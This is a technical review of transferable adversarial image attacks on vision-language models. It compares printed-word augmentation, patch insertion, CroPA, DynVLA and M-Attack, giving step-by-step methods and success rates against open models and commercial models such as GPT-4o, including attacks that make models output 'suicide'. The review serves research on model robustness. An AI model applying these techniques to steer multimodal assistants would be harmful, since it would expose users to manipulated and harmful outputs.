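Regardless of what the printed words mean, opaque letters also keep the pixels underneath from affecting the surrogate's output. Those pixels have zero gradient and don't change in that step, so the attack has to reach the target using only the uncovered pixels.

### Pasting in a patch

Patch insertion replaces step 3 and leaves the rest alone. The attacker takes a piece of another picture $x'$ and puts it over part of the current image. With a mask $m$ that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere:

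$$t(x_k)=(1-m)\odot x_k+m\odot x'$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Cheng and colleagues took the idea from a 2019 method for training object detectors on aerial photos. Their 2024 paper describes the operation in words and doesn't give the patch's size or position, so the operation is hard to reproduce exactly.

Admix also adds another picture, but blends it faintly over the whole image. If a pixel has a red value of 120, the corresponding pixel in the other picture has a value of 200, and Admix adds a fifth of the other picture, the surrogate gets 160 there. Every other pixel is also a mixture. With patch insertion, the surrogate gets 200 if the pixel lies inside the patch and 120 if it doesn't. The patch completely replaces the part of the original photo it covers, so that part receives no gradient. The Admix result looks like a cat with a slight haze, while the patched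 result looks like a cat next to a piece of a flower.

Papers in this field call both methods "semantic" augmentation, to distinguish them from "pixel-level" changes such as resizing. Li and colleagues later also used the term for SADCA's random crops and joined captions, which vary how much of the photo's own content the surrogate sees without adding anything from outside it.

### Training on several surrogates

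The sum in step 4 allows the attack to use an ensemble of models. Cheng and colleagues combine InstructBLIP and LLaVA-v1.5, which have different vision encoders. At every step, both models process the same printed image, and their losses count equally.

Models with equal weights can still have unequal influence, because the attack keeps only the sign of the combined gradient. If InstructBLIP's gradient at some pixel is +0.5 and LLaVA's is −0.2, the sum is +0.3, and the pixel moves in the direction set by InstructBLIP's gradient. A model with consistently larger gradients would set the direction at most pixels where the gradients have opposite signs.

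With "suicide" as the target, printing words during ensemble training raised the success rate over the same ensemble without printed words on 12 of the 13 victims, all except a version of BLIP-2. So the augmentation still helps when a second model is added. The paper calls this setting "cross vision encoder", which refers to the surrogates, not the victims.

The ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because each step of the attack runs forwards and backwards through an entire VLM, including a language model with billions of parameters. Zhang and colleagues call such attacks end-to-end. An encoder-based attack such as VT-Attack stops at the encoder's output, so each step takes much less compute, but it can't target a particular reply as directly.

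### Training on several prompts

In the multi-prompt version, step 2 draws a different prompt each time so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one wording. This applies the idea of augmentation to the prompt instead of the image. With "suicide" as the target, Cheng and colleagues found that adding printed words improved on multi-prompt training alone for all 13 victim models.

They took their prompts from *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*. In that paper, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) had asked a few months earlier whether one perturbed image could mislead a model whatever the user typed. Luo and colleagues compared training on a single prompt, training on ten prompts, and a new method called CroPA (Cross-Prompt Attack).

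CroPA also starts from a set of prompts but alters them during the optimisation. A language model turns each piece of a prompt into a vector, and CroPA adds a perturbation $\delta_t$ to those vectors. The two perturbations then pull in opposite directions. The one on the image lowers the loss towards the target text, while the one on the prompt raises it:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{\delta_t}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta,\,p+\delta_t),\,y^{*}\big)$$

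CroPA updates the image several times for each update of the prompt. Updating both every time made the attack sensitive to the prompt's step size, and it failed to converge if the steps were too large. After the optimisation, CroPA discards the prompt perturbations and tests the image with ordinary prompts.

Luo and colleagues tested the three approaches on OpenFlamingo with "unknown" as the target and a budget of 16/255. An attack counted as a success only if the reply matched the target exactly:

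| Task | One prompt | Ten prompts | CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that suit any image | 24% | 67% | 92% |
| Questions about the particular image | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| Classification | 21% | 64% | 70% |
| Captioning | 5% | 31% | 34% |
| Average | 22% | 62% | 74% |

Most of the improvement comes from using more than one prompt. CroPA adds another 12 points on average, but only 3 on captioning, the task that Cheng and colleagues use. Without CroPA, using more than ten prompts made little further difference. CroPA passed 60% after 500 steps, while training on ten prompts alone took more than 1,000.

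The target text also matters, in ways that are hard to predict. CroPA averaged 87% for "metaphor" but only 55% for "not sure", although "not sure" is a much more natural reply to a question about a picture. Neither the target's length nor its frequency explains the differences.

To explain why CroPA works, Luo and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that flattens long vectors into a two-dimensional map. On the map, the altered prompts cover a wider area than a larger set of ordinary prompts. But t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together and doesn't preserve areas, so the size of a region means little. In another test, every altered vector was still closest to the piece of text it started from. The alterations are therefore fairly small, even though the altered prompts and the originals hardly overlap on the map.

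CroPA's results also suggest that if competing content helps perturbations transfer between models, it probably has to be in the image. CroPA alters prompts so that they deliberately oppose the image perturbation, whereas a random printed word may or may not oppose it. Even so, its perturbations rarely transferred between models. Their success rate was close to zero on models with a very different architecture, and about 10% between InstructBLIP and BLIP-2, which Cheng and colleagues list as sharing an encoder. The exact-match test partly explains these low figures, but opposition from the prompt still seems to help mainly with transfer across prompts.

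### An angle as a measure of new meaning

Cheng and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that printed words add meaning in a way that other augmentations don't. One is a number, the Multi-semantic Angular Deviation Score (MADS), which they compute as follows:

1. Augment an image 300 times with each method and run all the copies through a vision encoder.
2. Reduce the resulting vectors to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most.
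3. Draw an arrow from the original image's point to each copy's point and note its angle $\theta$.
4. Average the angles for each method to get $\mu$.
5. Take the difference between the angle of the method to be scored, $\mu_m$, and the angle $\mu_j$ of each of $N$ plain methods such as dimming and resizing. Average those differences.

$$\text{MADS}(m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big|\arg\big(e^{i(\mu_m-\mu_j)}\big)\Big|,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\theta_k$$

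The exponential measures each difference the shorter way around the circle, so it never exceeds 180°. For example, suppose three plain methods move the image at angles of 20°, 30° and 40°. If pasted patches move it at 100°, the differences are 80°, 70° and 60°, and the score is their average, 70°. If printed words move it at 210°, the differences are 190°, 180° and 170°. The 190° difference counts as 170°, so the score is about 173°.

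In the paper's results, Admix scores lowest, patch insertion scores higher and printed words score highest. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that printed words add the most new information.

The score is limited because it keeps only two dimensions of an encoder's output, which has hundreds or more. Two methods can move an image in the same direction on the flat plot but in quite different directions in the full space. The axes also depend on which images go into the analysis, so adding or removing one method could change the angles of all the others.

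The formula also doesn't account for how far an image moves, so a method that barely changes the encoder's output can score as high as one that changes it completely, if the direction is unusual. It also handles angles inconsistently, because it measures differences the short way round the circle but averages the raw angles first. For example, two copies at 179° and −179° both point almost exactly left, but their average is 0°, which points right. If a method scatters its copies widely around the original, its average angle could be close to meaningless.

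Even a perfect measure of how unusual a direction is wouldn't show that the direction is useful. Replacing the cat with random noise would probably also move the image somewhere that resizing never does, but Lin and colleagues wanted the opposite kind of augmentation, one that leaves the loss on a clean image about the same.

The score predicts that Admix will do worst, patches better and printed words best, but the paper's attack results don't follow that order in any of four comparisons. With "suicide" as the target and InstructBLIP as the surrogate, the average success rates are 28.4% for Admix, 25.7% for patches and 48.9% for words. With LLaVA as the surrogate, they are 21.4%, 7.0% and 18.0%. With "unknown" as the target, patches do slightly better than words on average, and Admix does worst, for both surrogates. Printed words still do well overall.

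Another problem with the score is that it treats the plain methods as one group that moves images in roughly one direction, even though their results differ widely. In the test with "suicide" and InstructBLIP, random resizing (DIM) averaged 30.2%, while dimming (SIM) averaged 11.0%, which is lower than PGD without any augmentation.

### Attention maps

Grad-CAM uses gradients to colour the parts of an image that contribute most to a model's output. For a picture of a cat, the coloured area stayed on the cat after every pixel-level augmentation and after Admix. Only printed words moved the whole area elsewhere, which Cheng and colleagues describe as true semantic augmentation.

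The evidence consists of example pictures, without a measurement over many images. The maps also show the copies with printed words that the surrogate receives during optimisation. The victim receives an image without words, so its map could look quite different. Connecting the maps with transfer would require maps of the finished images in the victim models.

Zhang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that one model's map is much use for predicting another's. They compared the full rankings of patches as well as the overlap of the most important ones, discussed earlier. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.03 between LLaVA and the encoder inside it, CLIP ViT-L/14, and −0.07 between SigLIP and the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16. They describe Grad-CAM applied directly to an encoder as too biased towards that model to guide an attack.

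Maps that take the caption into account did better. Zhang and colleagues used Grad-ECLIP, which marks the areas that make CLIP match an image to a given description, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.33 with LLaVA's. They also hid parts of images and counted how many of the important words in the original caption remained. Hiding the areas Grad-ECLIP marked consistently removed more of these words than hiding the same number of random patches. This test is better evidence than a map alone because it measures how changing the image affects the answer.

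They therefore attribute poor transfer to where an attack disturbs the image. VT-Attack disturbed only 41% of the patches that mattered most to the caption, and the strength of the disturbance was almost unrelated to a patch's relevance (correlation 0.05). Much of its effect fell on the background. Their own attack, GDA, allows larger changes in the areas that matter to the caption and smaller ones elsewhere, with the same average budget.

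Cheng and colleagues see it as a good sign when printed words draw the surrogate's attention away from the cat, but Zhang and colleagues would expect an attack to transfer better if it concentrated on the cat. Both could be right, since words printed in different places might spread the perturbation over the whole picture, including parts of the cat that plain PGD makes little use of. Measuring which parts of the finished perturbations contribute most to the attack, with and without printed words, would test this.

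Admix is also evidence against the attention argument. It had the highest average success rate of all the methods with LLaVA as the surrogate and "suicide" as the target, even though it didn't move the coloured area. Better transfer therefore doesn't require moving the surrogate's attention.

### Matching scores

Cheng and colleagues also compared the encoder's vector for each augmented image with the vectors for several words. They used "cat" for the original subject, "flower" for the picture added by Admix and patch insertion, and "table" and "dog" for the words printed by typographic augmentation. They found that the image took on the added concepts only with typographic augmentation.

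This result is believable because OpenAI researchers reported in 2021 that CLIP responds to written words in a picture much as it responds to the things they name, and the surrogates' encoders belong to the same family. Printing "dog" may not have the same effect on DINOv2, which learned without captions and might treat the letters only as shapes.

But the result undermines the wider claim about semantic augmentation. If only printed words add meaning that the encoder registers, then a pasted flower adds none, and patch insertion must help for some other reason. The chart averages all the other methods together, so we can't tell from it whether the pasted flower raised the score for "flower". In the 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues nevertheless describe patch insertion as one of two augmentations that work at the semantic level.

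### Other explanations

All three pieces of evidence describe how the encoder represents an augmented image. None of them varies the amount of added meaning while keeping everything else the same, so they can't separate the effect of meaning from the effects of other changes that come with it. Printed words also cover part of the picture, add sharp edges and make each step different from the last, and any of these could reduce overfitting.

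Simple controls would help to separate them. An attacker could print strings of random letters, paste in grey rectangles the same size as the patches, or print "cat" on a photo of a cat. If these worked as well as random words, the added meaning would contribute little. The 2024 paper doesn't include such controls, but its comparison of word types comes close. If words worked by suggesting objects that compete with the cat, nouns should work better than verbs. Cheng and colleagues found no consistent difference, and adjectives did only slightly worse. They used nouns in the remaining experiments for simplicity.

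Printing three words per step also worked better than printing one. More words add more meaning, but they also cover more of the picture and vary it more, so any of these effects could explain the improvement.

Another possible explanation is that augmentations bring the surrogate's gradient closer to the victim's, regardless of what the added words or images mean. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), a study that set out to reproduce CroPA's results and extend them to other models and images, cites work that identifies gradient misalignment as a key factor limiting transfer. When the two gradients point in different directions, a step that lowers the loss on one model may not lower it on the other. Averaging over random changes, such as a printed word, a pasted flower or a different size, could reduce this misalignment. Researchers could test this on open victim models by measuring the angle between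 the two gradients with and without each augmentation. This test would be more direct than MADS because it would involve the victim.

The claims about the cause have become more cautious since 2024. The original abstract mentions "two key factors that influence transferability performance". The published abstract says only that these factors "may influence transferability" and limits the finding to same-encoder transfer.

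## How much do patches and printed words add to an attack?

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, printing random words during the optimisation at least tripled the average success rate, while pasting in patches helped much less. They attacked 300 photos from the COCO dataset of everyday scenes, using 1,000 steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The surrogates were the 7-billion-parameter versions of InstructBLIP and LLaVA-v1.5. An attack succeeded if the victim model's reply contained "suicide". All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a historical baseline.

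### Average success rates

These are averages over the victims, with each victim counted equally:

| Augmentation | Eight victims, InstructBLIP as surrogate | Five victims, LLaVA as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| Pasted patches (AIP) | 26% | 7% |
| Admix | 28% | 21% |
| Random resizing and padding (DIM) | 30% | 16% |
| Printed words (TATM) | 49% | 18% |

The word "suicide" never appeared in replies to the unaltered photos, so the perturbations caused all of these successes. This measure is therefore cleaner than one that counts any wrong answer.

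Patches did worse than several methods that only change pixels, including DIM. This result goes against the paper's general claim that adding meaning helps. The results for printed words fit the claim well when InstructBLIP was the surrogate. With LLaVA as the surrogate, the two best methods both added content, but DIM was close behind them and patches did far worse.

Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance. A success rate near 30%, measured on 300 photos, has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. Patches, Admix and DIM could easily rank in a different order in the InstructBLIP column if the test used different photos, and so could the top three in the LLaVA column. The 19-point lead of printed words over DIM with InstructBLIP is much too large to be chance.

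It's unclear why printed words lead by so much with one surrogate and not with the other. The two surrogates differ in vision encoder, projector and input image size, and each has its own set of victim models.

Printed words slightly weaken the attack on the surrogate itself. Its success rate fell from 100% to 96% on InstructBLIP and from 96% to 89% on LLaVA, as we'd expect if the augmentation reduces overfitting.

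### Results for each victim

The averages hide large differences between victims. In the first version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues also tested each image with a prompt that they hadn't used in the optimisation. These are the success rates with InstructBLIP-7B as the surrogate:

| Victim (language model) | No augmentation | Printed words | No augmentation, new prompt | Printed words, new prompt |
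|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (OPT-2.7B) | 21.6% | 53.5% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| BLIP-2 (OPT-6.7B) | 16.6% | 64.1% | 18.9% | 64.8% |
| BLIP-2 (FlanT5-XL) | 11.6% | 42.9% | 12.3% | 39.9% |
| BLIP-2 (FlanT5-XXL) | 16.0% | 54.5% | 14.6% | 55.8% |
| InstructBLIP (FlanT5-XL) | 23.3% | 57.8% | 2.0% | 10.3% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-13B) | 26.3% | 66.1% | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-7B) | 8.6% | 26.9% | 8.3% | 27.6% |
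| MiniGPT-4 (Llama-2-7B) | 6.6% | 25.6% | 6.6% | 25.6% |

Printed words helped the attack on every victim model, by 18 to 48 points with the original prompt. MiniGPT-4 was the hardest to attack, even though it has the same vision encoder as the other victims.

Changing the prompt made almost no difference to BLIP-2, but it cut the success rate on InstructBLIP with FlanT5-XL from 57.8% to 10.3%. The likely reason is that InstructBLIP's projector takes both the image and the prompt as input, and the prompt affects which visual information it passes on. BLIP-2's projector receives only the image, so a new prompt doesn't change its output. The last row of the table is probably a copying error, because the paper gives the same pair of rates for both prompts and for the target "unknown" with the new prompt.

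InstructBLIP's projector may also explain why plain PGD did worse on InstructBLIP-13B with the 100 rewordings of "describe the image" that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the paper's revised version.

The figures for LLaVA are less reliable. The first version of the paper gives the same two success rates, 1.7% without augmentation and 22.3% with printed words, for LLaVA-v1.5-13B in one place and for LLaVA-v1.6-13B in another, so at least one label must be wrong. The starting rates are also very low (1.7% of 300 photos is five photos), and even a ninefold improvement on 2% leaves more than four attacks in five failing.

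### Wrong descriptions and chosen words

Adding printed words to PGD lowered CLIPScore, which measures how well the reply fits the original photo, by only one point. Averaged over the same eight victims with the original prompt, the score was 25.4 for clean photos, 16.9 after plain PGD and 15.9 after PGD with printed words. On the surrogate, where nearly every reply contained the target word, it was about 14.

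Plain PGD therefore caused most of the damage to the descriptions. Only 16% of the replies to its images contained "suicide", but many of the others had probably stopped describing the photo. Adding printed words tripled the share of replies with the target word but lowered CLIPScore by only one more point. With these victim models, the augmentation mainly helps the attacker get a chosen word into the reply.

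This makes sense because the perturbation scrambles the output of the encoder that all these victim models share. Making a model output one particular word also depends on how its projector and language model process the encoder's output, so attacks that target a specific word overfit more easily.

The results were different for LLaVA. On the 13-billion-parameter model, plain PGD lowered CLIPScore from 27.5 to 24.4, and the attack with printed words lowered it to 22.5, so most replies probably still described the photo.

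### How many words, and which ones?

Printing three words at each step instead of one made the attack more effective, as measured by lower CLIPScores on the victim models. Cheng and colleagues also ran each victim model on the same image repeatedly, and the success rate rose with the number of runs, especially for images made with printed words.

Repeated runs matter because a VLM's replies usually involve some random choice. If an image has a 20% chance of producing the target word in each reply, and the replies are independent, the chance of getting it at least once in five replies is $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. A success rate from a single run therefore understates the risk from an image that reaches many users.

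The next table gives success rates by type of word, for perturbations that the team evidently computed on both surrogates together, since they succeeded on each of them at least 94% of the time:

| Victim | Adjectives | Verbs | Nouns | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (OPT-6.7B) | 32.2% | 29.9% | 35.2% | 37.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama-2-7B) | 16.6% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 19.9% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-13B) | 39.5% | 45.5% | 45.9% | 46.5% |
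| LLaVA-v1.6 (Mistral-7B) | 7.0% | 10.6% | 12.6% | 9.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (Vicuna-13B) | 7.6% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Average | 20.6% | 22.8% | 24.1% | 25.2% |

Mixing word types gave the highest rate on four of the five victim models. This would fit the idea that variety helps more than the meaning of any one kind of word, but its average lead over nouns is only about one point, well within the noise.

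### Ensembles and multiple prompts

Adding a second surrogate lets one image attack models with either encoder, but it can make the attack weaker on each of them. The next table compares perturbations computed on the one surrogate that has the victim's encoder with perturbations computed on both surrogates, using figures from the first version of the paper:

| Victim | One surrogate, no words | Both surrogates, no words | One surrogate, words | Both surrogates, words |
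|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (OPT-6.7B) | 16.6% | 13.0% | 64.1% | 18.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama-2-7B) | 6.6% | 3.0% | 25.6% | 14.7% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-13B) | 26.3% | 15.3% | 66.1% | 20.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 (Mistral-7B) | 0.7% | 3.3% | 18.6% | 16.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (Vicuna-13B) | 1.7% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

An attacker who knew BLIP-2's encoder would do more than three times better against it with a single surrogate than with the ensemble, even when the ensemble used printed words. The ensemble has to attack two models with the same budget and number of steps. The surrogates also take images of different sizes, 224 by 224 pixels for InstructBLIP and 336 by 336 for LLaVA, so at least one of them has to work from a resized copy.

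The balance between the two encoders seems unstable. In the test of word types, the ensemble with nouns reached 35.2% on BLIP-2 and 45.9% on InstructBLIP-13B, about twice the rates in the table above. On LLaVA-v1.6-13B it reached only 11.3%, less than half the rate in the table.

Multi-prompt training, which used 85 requests for a caption, changed the results less. When combined with printed words, it gave 63.8% on BLIP-2 (OPT-6.7B), compared with 64.1% for printed words and a single prompt. The figures were 29.9% and 25.6% on MiniGPT-4 (Llama-2-7B), and 56.5% and 66.1% on InstructBLIP-13B. An average over many new prompts would test multi-prompt training better than these figures do.

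### Every victim shares an encoder with its surrogate

None of these results measures transfer to unseen encoders, because every victim shares its encoder with a surrogate, even in the ensemble tests. Cheng and colleagues could have tested this transfer for every augmentation, without computing new perturbations, by giving the InstructBLIP images to the LLaVA victims and the LLaVA images to the others.

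The paper also gives individual examples of altered images drawing harmful replies from two more models, MiniGPT-5 and LLaVA-Plus, which it calls cutting-edge. It reports no success rate, so the examples show that the attack can work on these models but not how often. The models' names suggest that both belong to families already in the main comparison, and they may well use the same encoders.

Tests of other attacks suggest that the missing experiment could have produced poor results. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA with different vision encoders, all trained to resist attacks, while keeping the same language model. Untargeted perturbations transferred well between encoders of the same family but poorly between families. Sharing a language model made little difference. *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025), whose attack makes models describe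 things that aren't in the picture, also found better transfer between models with the same encoder architecture.

Zhang and colleagues tested victim models with encoders that the surrogate lacked, but they used only untargeted attacks and no printed words. Making a model produce a chosen word is harder, so we can't tell from their results how well typographic augmentation would work on a new encoder.

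### Later comparisons

No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026, and later papers have mostly cited typographic augmentation without testing it. The closest comparison is in *Improving Adversarial Transferability in MLLMs via Dynamic Vision-Language Alignment Attack* (Gu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which used the same families of models and the same budget but ran 2,000 steps on 1,000 COCO photos. It tested DIM, TIM and SIA but not printed words. It cites printed words as a "pixel-level" augmentation, although Cheng and colleagues contrast them with that category. Jindong Gu is an author of both papers, so this comparison isn't fully independent.

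Their method, DynVLA, leaves the picture alone and disturbs the surrogate's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the answer. Each step works like this:

1. Pick one of the vectors that represent the image at random.
2. Raise the attention weights around it with a smooth bump that covers three to five vectors on each side of a square.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
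4. Compute the loss and take an ordinary PGD step.

Printed words may help an attack by drawing the surrogate's attention elsewhere. DynVLA helps test this idea because it moves the attention without adding any words or objects. With InstructBLIP-7B as the surrogate, "unknown" as the target and classification prompts, it raised the average success rate over nine victims from 7.5% to 48.3%, so large gains are possible without adding meaning to the image.

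Printed words and DynVLA can be roughly compared for the target "unknown" on seven victims that appear in both papers, using prompts that ask for a description. Without augmentation, the average success rates are close, at 2.6% in the tests by Cheng and colleagues and 3.3% in those by Gu and colleagues. Printed words reached 10.9% and DynVLA 27.7%. Gu and colleagues also used a stricter test, which required the reply (or, for MiniGPT-4, its first sentence) to match the target exactly. But they ran twice as many steps, and DynVLA gains more from extra steps than plain PGD does. DynVLA is probably the stronger method for this target, though only a test with equal settings could confirm it.

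The choice of surrogate made an even bigger difference. In the classification test, DynVLA averaged 65.0% with InstructBLIP-FlanT5-XXL as the surrogate and 7.6% with MiniGPT-4-Vicuna-13B, although both have the same encoder as all the victims. Cheng and colleagues used one surrogate per encoder, so their averages could be very different with other surrogates.

LLaVA was a poor surrogate in this paper too. DynVLA raised the success rate only from 4.3% to 5.7% on LLaVA-v1.5-13B, and from 0.7% to 1.5% on LLaVA-v1.6-13B. Gu and colleagues kept LLaVA separate from the other models because perturbations made at one image resolution are hard to transfer to another. They also tested images made on InstructBLIP against InternVL, Qwen-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision. Exact matches were hard to get on these models, and Gu and colleagues report individual successes instead of a rate.

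The target text can matter as much as the augmentation. When Gu and colleagues changed the target from "unknown" to "cat", DynVLA succeeded more than 80% of the time on every victim, while sentences such as "I am sorry" did worse than "unknown". *Revisiting CroPA* repeated the cross-prompt attack on Flamingo with six target texts, and success on captioning prompts ranged from 0.1% to 68.9%. Cheng and colleagues used two target words. With "unknown", the same printed-word method never passed 17% on the eight victims attacked using InstructBLIP as the surrogate. The 49% average for "suicide" applies only to that word, and other harmful words could be much easier or harder to insert.

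Tests on 2026 models also leave out printed words. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compares six augmentations on six commercial models, keeping the rest of the attack fixed. The average success rate was 67.5% with no augmentation and 85.5% with the best one, which changes properties such as brightness and colour. It beat Admix, the only one of the six that adds content from another picture, on all six models. This is further evidence that adding meaningful content has no general advantage, though printed words could still have one.

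*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) compares its method with six earlier transfer attacks, and *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) uses many of the same ones. None of these attacks adds printed words during optimisation. Most of them optimise the image so that its vector resembles that of a chosen target picture, whereas Cheng and colleagues optimise for a particular reply from the language model. Printed words would be easy to add to these attacks, but nobody seems to have published a test of the combination.

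## Do augmented attacks work on commercial models?

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the best published attacks make most of the commercial models tested describe a target picture chosen by the attacker more than half of the time. The success rate falls quickly with smaller budgets and differs widely between models. Most of these attacks rely on random cropping.

### Expectations before 2025

Early tests suggested that commercial models were hard to attack. In 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues used SSA-CWA to attack Google's chatbot Bard. The attack succeeded on 22% of images, and Bard rejected 5%. SSA-CWA used several surrogates, randomly altered the image's frequencies, and searched for perturbations that still worked when the pixels changed slightly.

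Steering a model towards a chosen description looked even harder. AttackVLM (2023) takes a target picture, such as a photo of a child eating cake, and changes the original photo until CLIP gives the two pictures similar embedding vectors. This worked better than matching the photo to a written target, and most later attacks on commercial models also used target pictures. AnyAttack (2024) instead trains a neural network on a large collection of images to produce a perturbation for any target picture. Its images often have a visible, template-like pattern.

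*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on 100 photos, with perturbations of up to 16/255. On GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AttackVLM succeeded at most 2% of the time and SSA-CWA at most 9%. AnyAttack succeeded 42% of the time on GPT-4o, 48% on Gemini and 23% on Claude.

Vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract" appeared in the models' answers in 6% to 21% of failed attacks on GPT-4o and 45% to 76% on Gemini. The models seemed to detect something odd without being able to identify it. The failed perturbations were spread almost evenly over the picture and contained little recognisable detail.

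### M-Attack: cropping towards a target

Li and colleagues' own method, M-Attack, adds random cropping to AttackVLM's idea. Each step goes like this:

1. Take a random crop of the current image, covering at least half of it, and resize the crop to the full size.
2. Crop the target picture in the same way, or leave it whole.
3. Run both through three versions of CLIP and compute the cosine similarity of their embeddings in each.
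4. Average the three similarities and change the pixels by a small step that raises the average.
5. Clip the perturbation to the budget, then draw new crops.

With $c$ and $c'$ for the random crops, $x_{\text{tar}}$ for the target picture and $f_1,\dots,f_m$ for the surrogates, the objective is:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{c,c'}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\Big(f_j\big(c(x+\delta)\big),\,f_j\big(c'(x_{\text{tar}})\big)\Big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\epsilon$$

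Like VT-Attack, M-Attack uses only encoders, so it is cheap to run but can't dictate the exact words of the reply.

Li and colleagues set two conditions for the crops. Any two crops $c_i$ and $c_j$ must overlap, and together they must cover more of the picture than either does alone:

$$c_i\cap c_j\neq\emptyset,\qquad |c_i\cup c_j|>|c_i|,\qquad |c_i\cup c_j|>|c_j|$$

The overlap between crops keeps the perturbation consistent from one step to the next, and the differences between them add variety. Two crops that each cover more than half of a picture always overlap. Crops covering only 10% to 40% often don't, and using them lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 95% to 57%. If every crop covers the whole picture, the method becomes plain matching.

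Plain matching produced the highest similarity between the two whole images on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the commercial models, which is another case of overfitting. Cropping and resizing counter this by making each large part of the image resemble the target by itself.

Li and colleagues also sketch a proof that matching parts of two pictures can bring them closer than matching the whole pictures. But their experiment suggests that closeness on the surrogate doesn't make an attack transfer, so the proof explains little of the result.

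### Results at three budgets

These are M-Attack's success rates on 100 photos:

| Victim | 16/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 46% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 5% | 1% |

Halving the budget from 16/255 cost the attack little on GPT-4o but almost everything on Claude. At 4/255 it was weak on all three.

Models that reason before answering resisted M-Attack no better than ordinary models. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on o1 and 81% on Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it succeeded 35% of the time with extended thinking and 37% without. Li and colleagues suggest this is because these models reason only in text, after the vision component they share with the ordinary versions has already misread the image.

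### What counts as a success

The 95% success rate on GPT-4o depends on a lenient test. GPT-4o captions both the altered photo and the target picture, and a judge model rates the captions' similarity from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the score is above 0.3. The judge's instructions describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", with the same general theme but different descriptions. For the target picture of a child eating cake, the caption "people around a table with food" might therefore pass.

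Li and colleagues also ran the attack on 1,000 photos and reported how success changes with the threshold:

| Score must exceed | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

About a quarter of GPT-4o's replies were close enough to pass at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. The drop was larger for AnyAttack, whose success rate on GPT-4o fell from 41.9% to 8.2%.

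The keyword matching rate is a second measure that relies less on a judge's overall impression. People label each target picture with a few keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and GPT-4o checks which of them, or their near-synonyms, appear in the victim model's description. Li and colleagues reviewed 20% of these checks by hand. For M-Attack on GPT-4o, at least a quarter of the keywords (in effect, one keyword) matched 82% of the time, at least half matched 54% of the time, and all matched 13% of the time.

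The last figure, 13%, is low because a reply fails if it misses a single keyword. If each of three keywords independently had a 50% chance of appearing in a reply, only 12.5% of replies would contain all three. Even an accurate caption of the target picture might leave one out. The 13% therefore measures how often the attack conveys the whole scene, and many of the other 87% of replies still name the scene's main subject.

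The loosest level, which requires only one matching keyword, is too lenient because common words can match by chance. In later tests on GPT-6 models, AttackVLM's images matched at least one keyword 11% to 18% of the time, even though the judge almost never counted them as successes. A one-keyword rate of 20% would therefore be weak evidence that an attack worked.

### Which parts of M-Attack matter?

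Most attacks failed when Li and colleagues left the photo uncropped, but leaving the target uncropped made only a marginal difference. Replacing the ensemble with a single surrogate reduced both the success rate and the keyword rates by about 40%.

The surrogates also complement each other. Dropping one version of CLIP cut the success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash from 78% to 39%, and dropping a different one cut it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 26% to 3%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the size of the squares each encoder cuts an image into. Encoders with small squares add fine detail to the perturbation, while those with large squares preserve the overall shape.

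Random rotation and translation (shifting the picture) worked fairly well in place of cropping, but colour jitter, which randomly changes colours, did not. Li and colleagues explain that rotating or shifting a picture pushes part of it out of the frame, so the surrogate still receives only a part, while colour jitter leaves the whole picture in the frame.

Another possible explanation is that cropping, rotation and translation help because they also move the picture relative to the encoder's grid of squares, whereas colour jitter leaves every pixel in place. A test could shift the image by a few pixels and wrap the lost edge round to the other side, which would move the picture without removing any of it.

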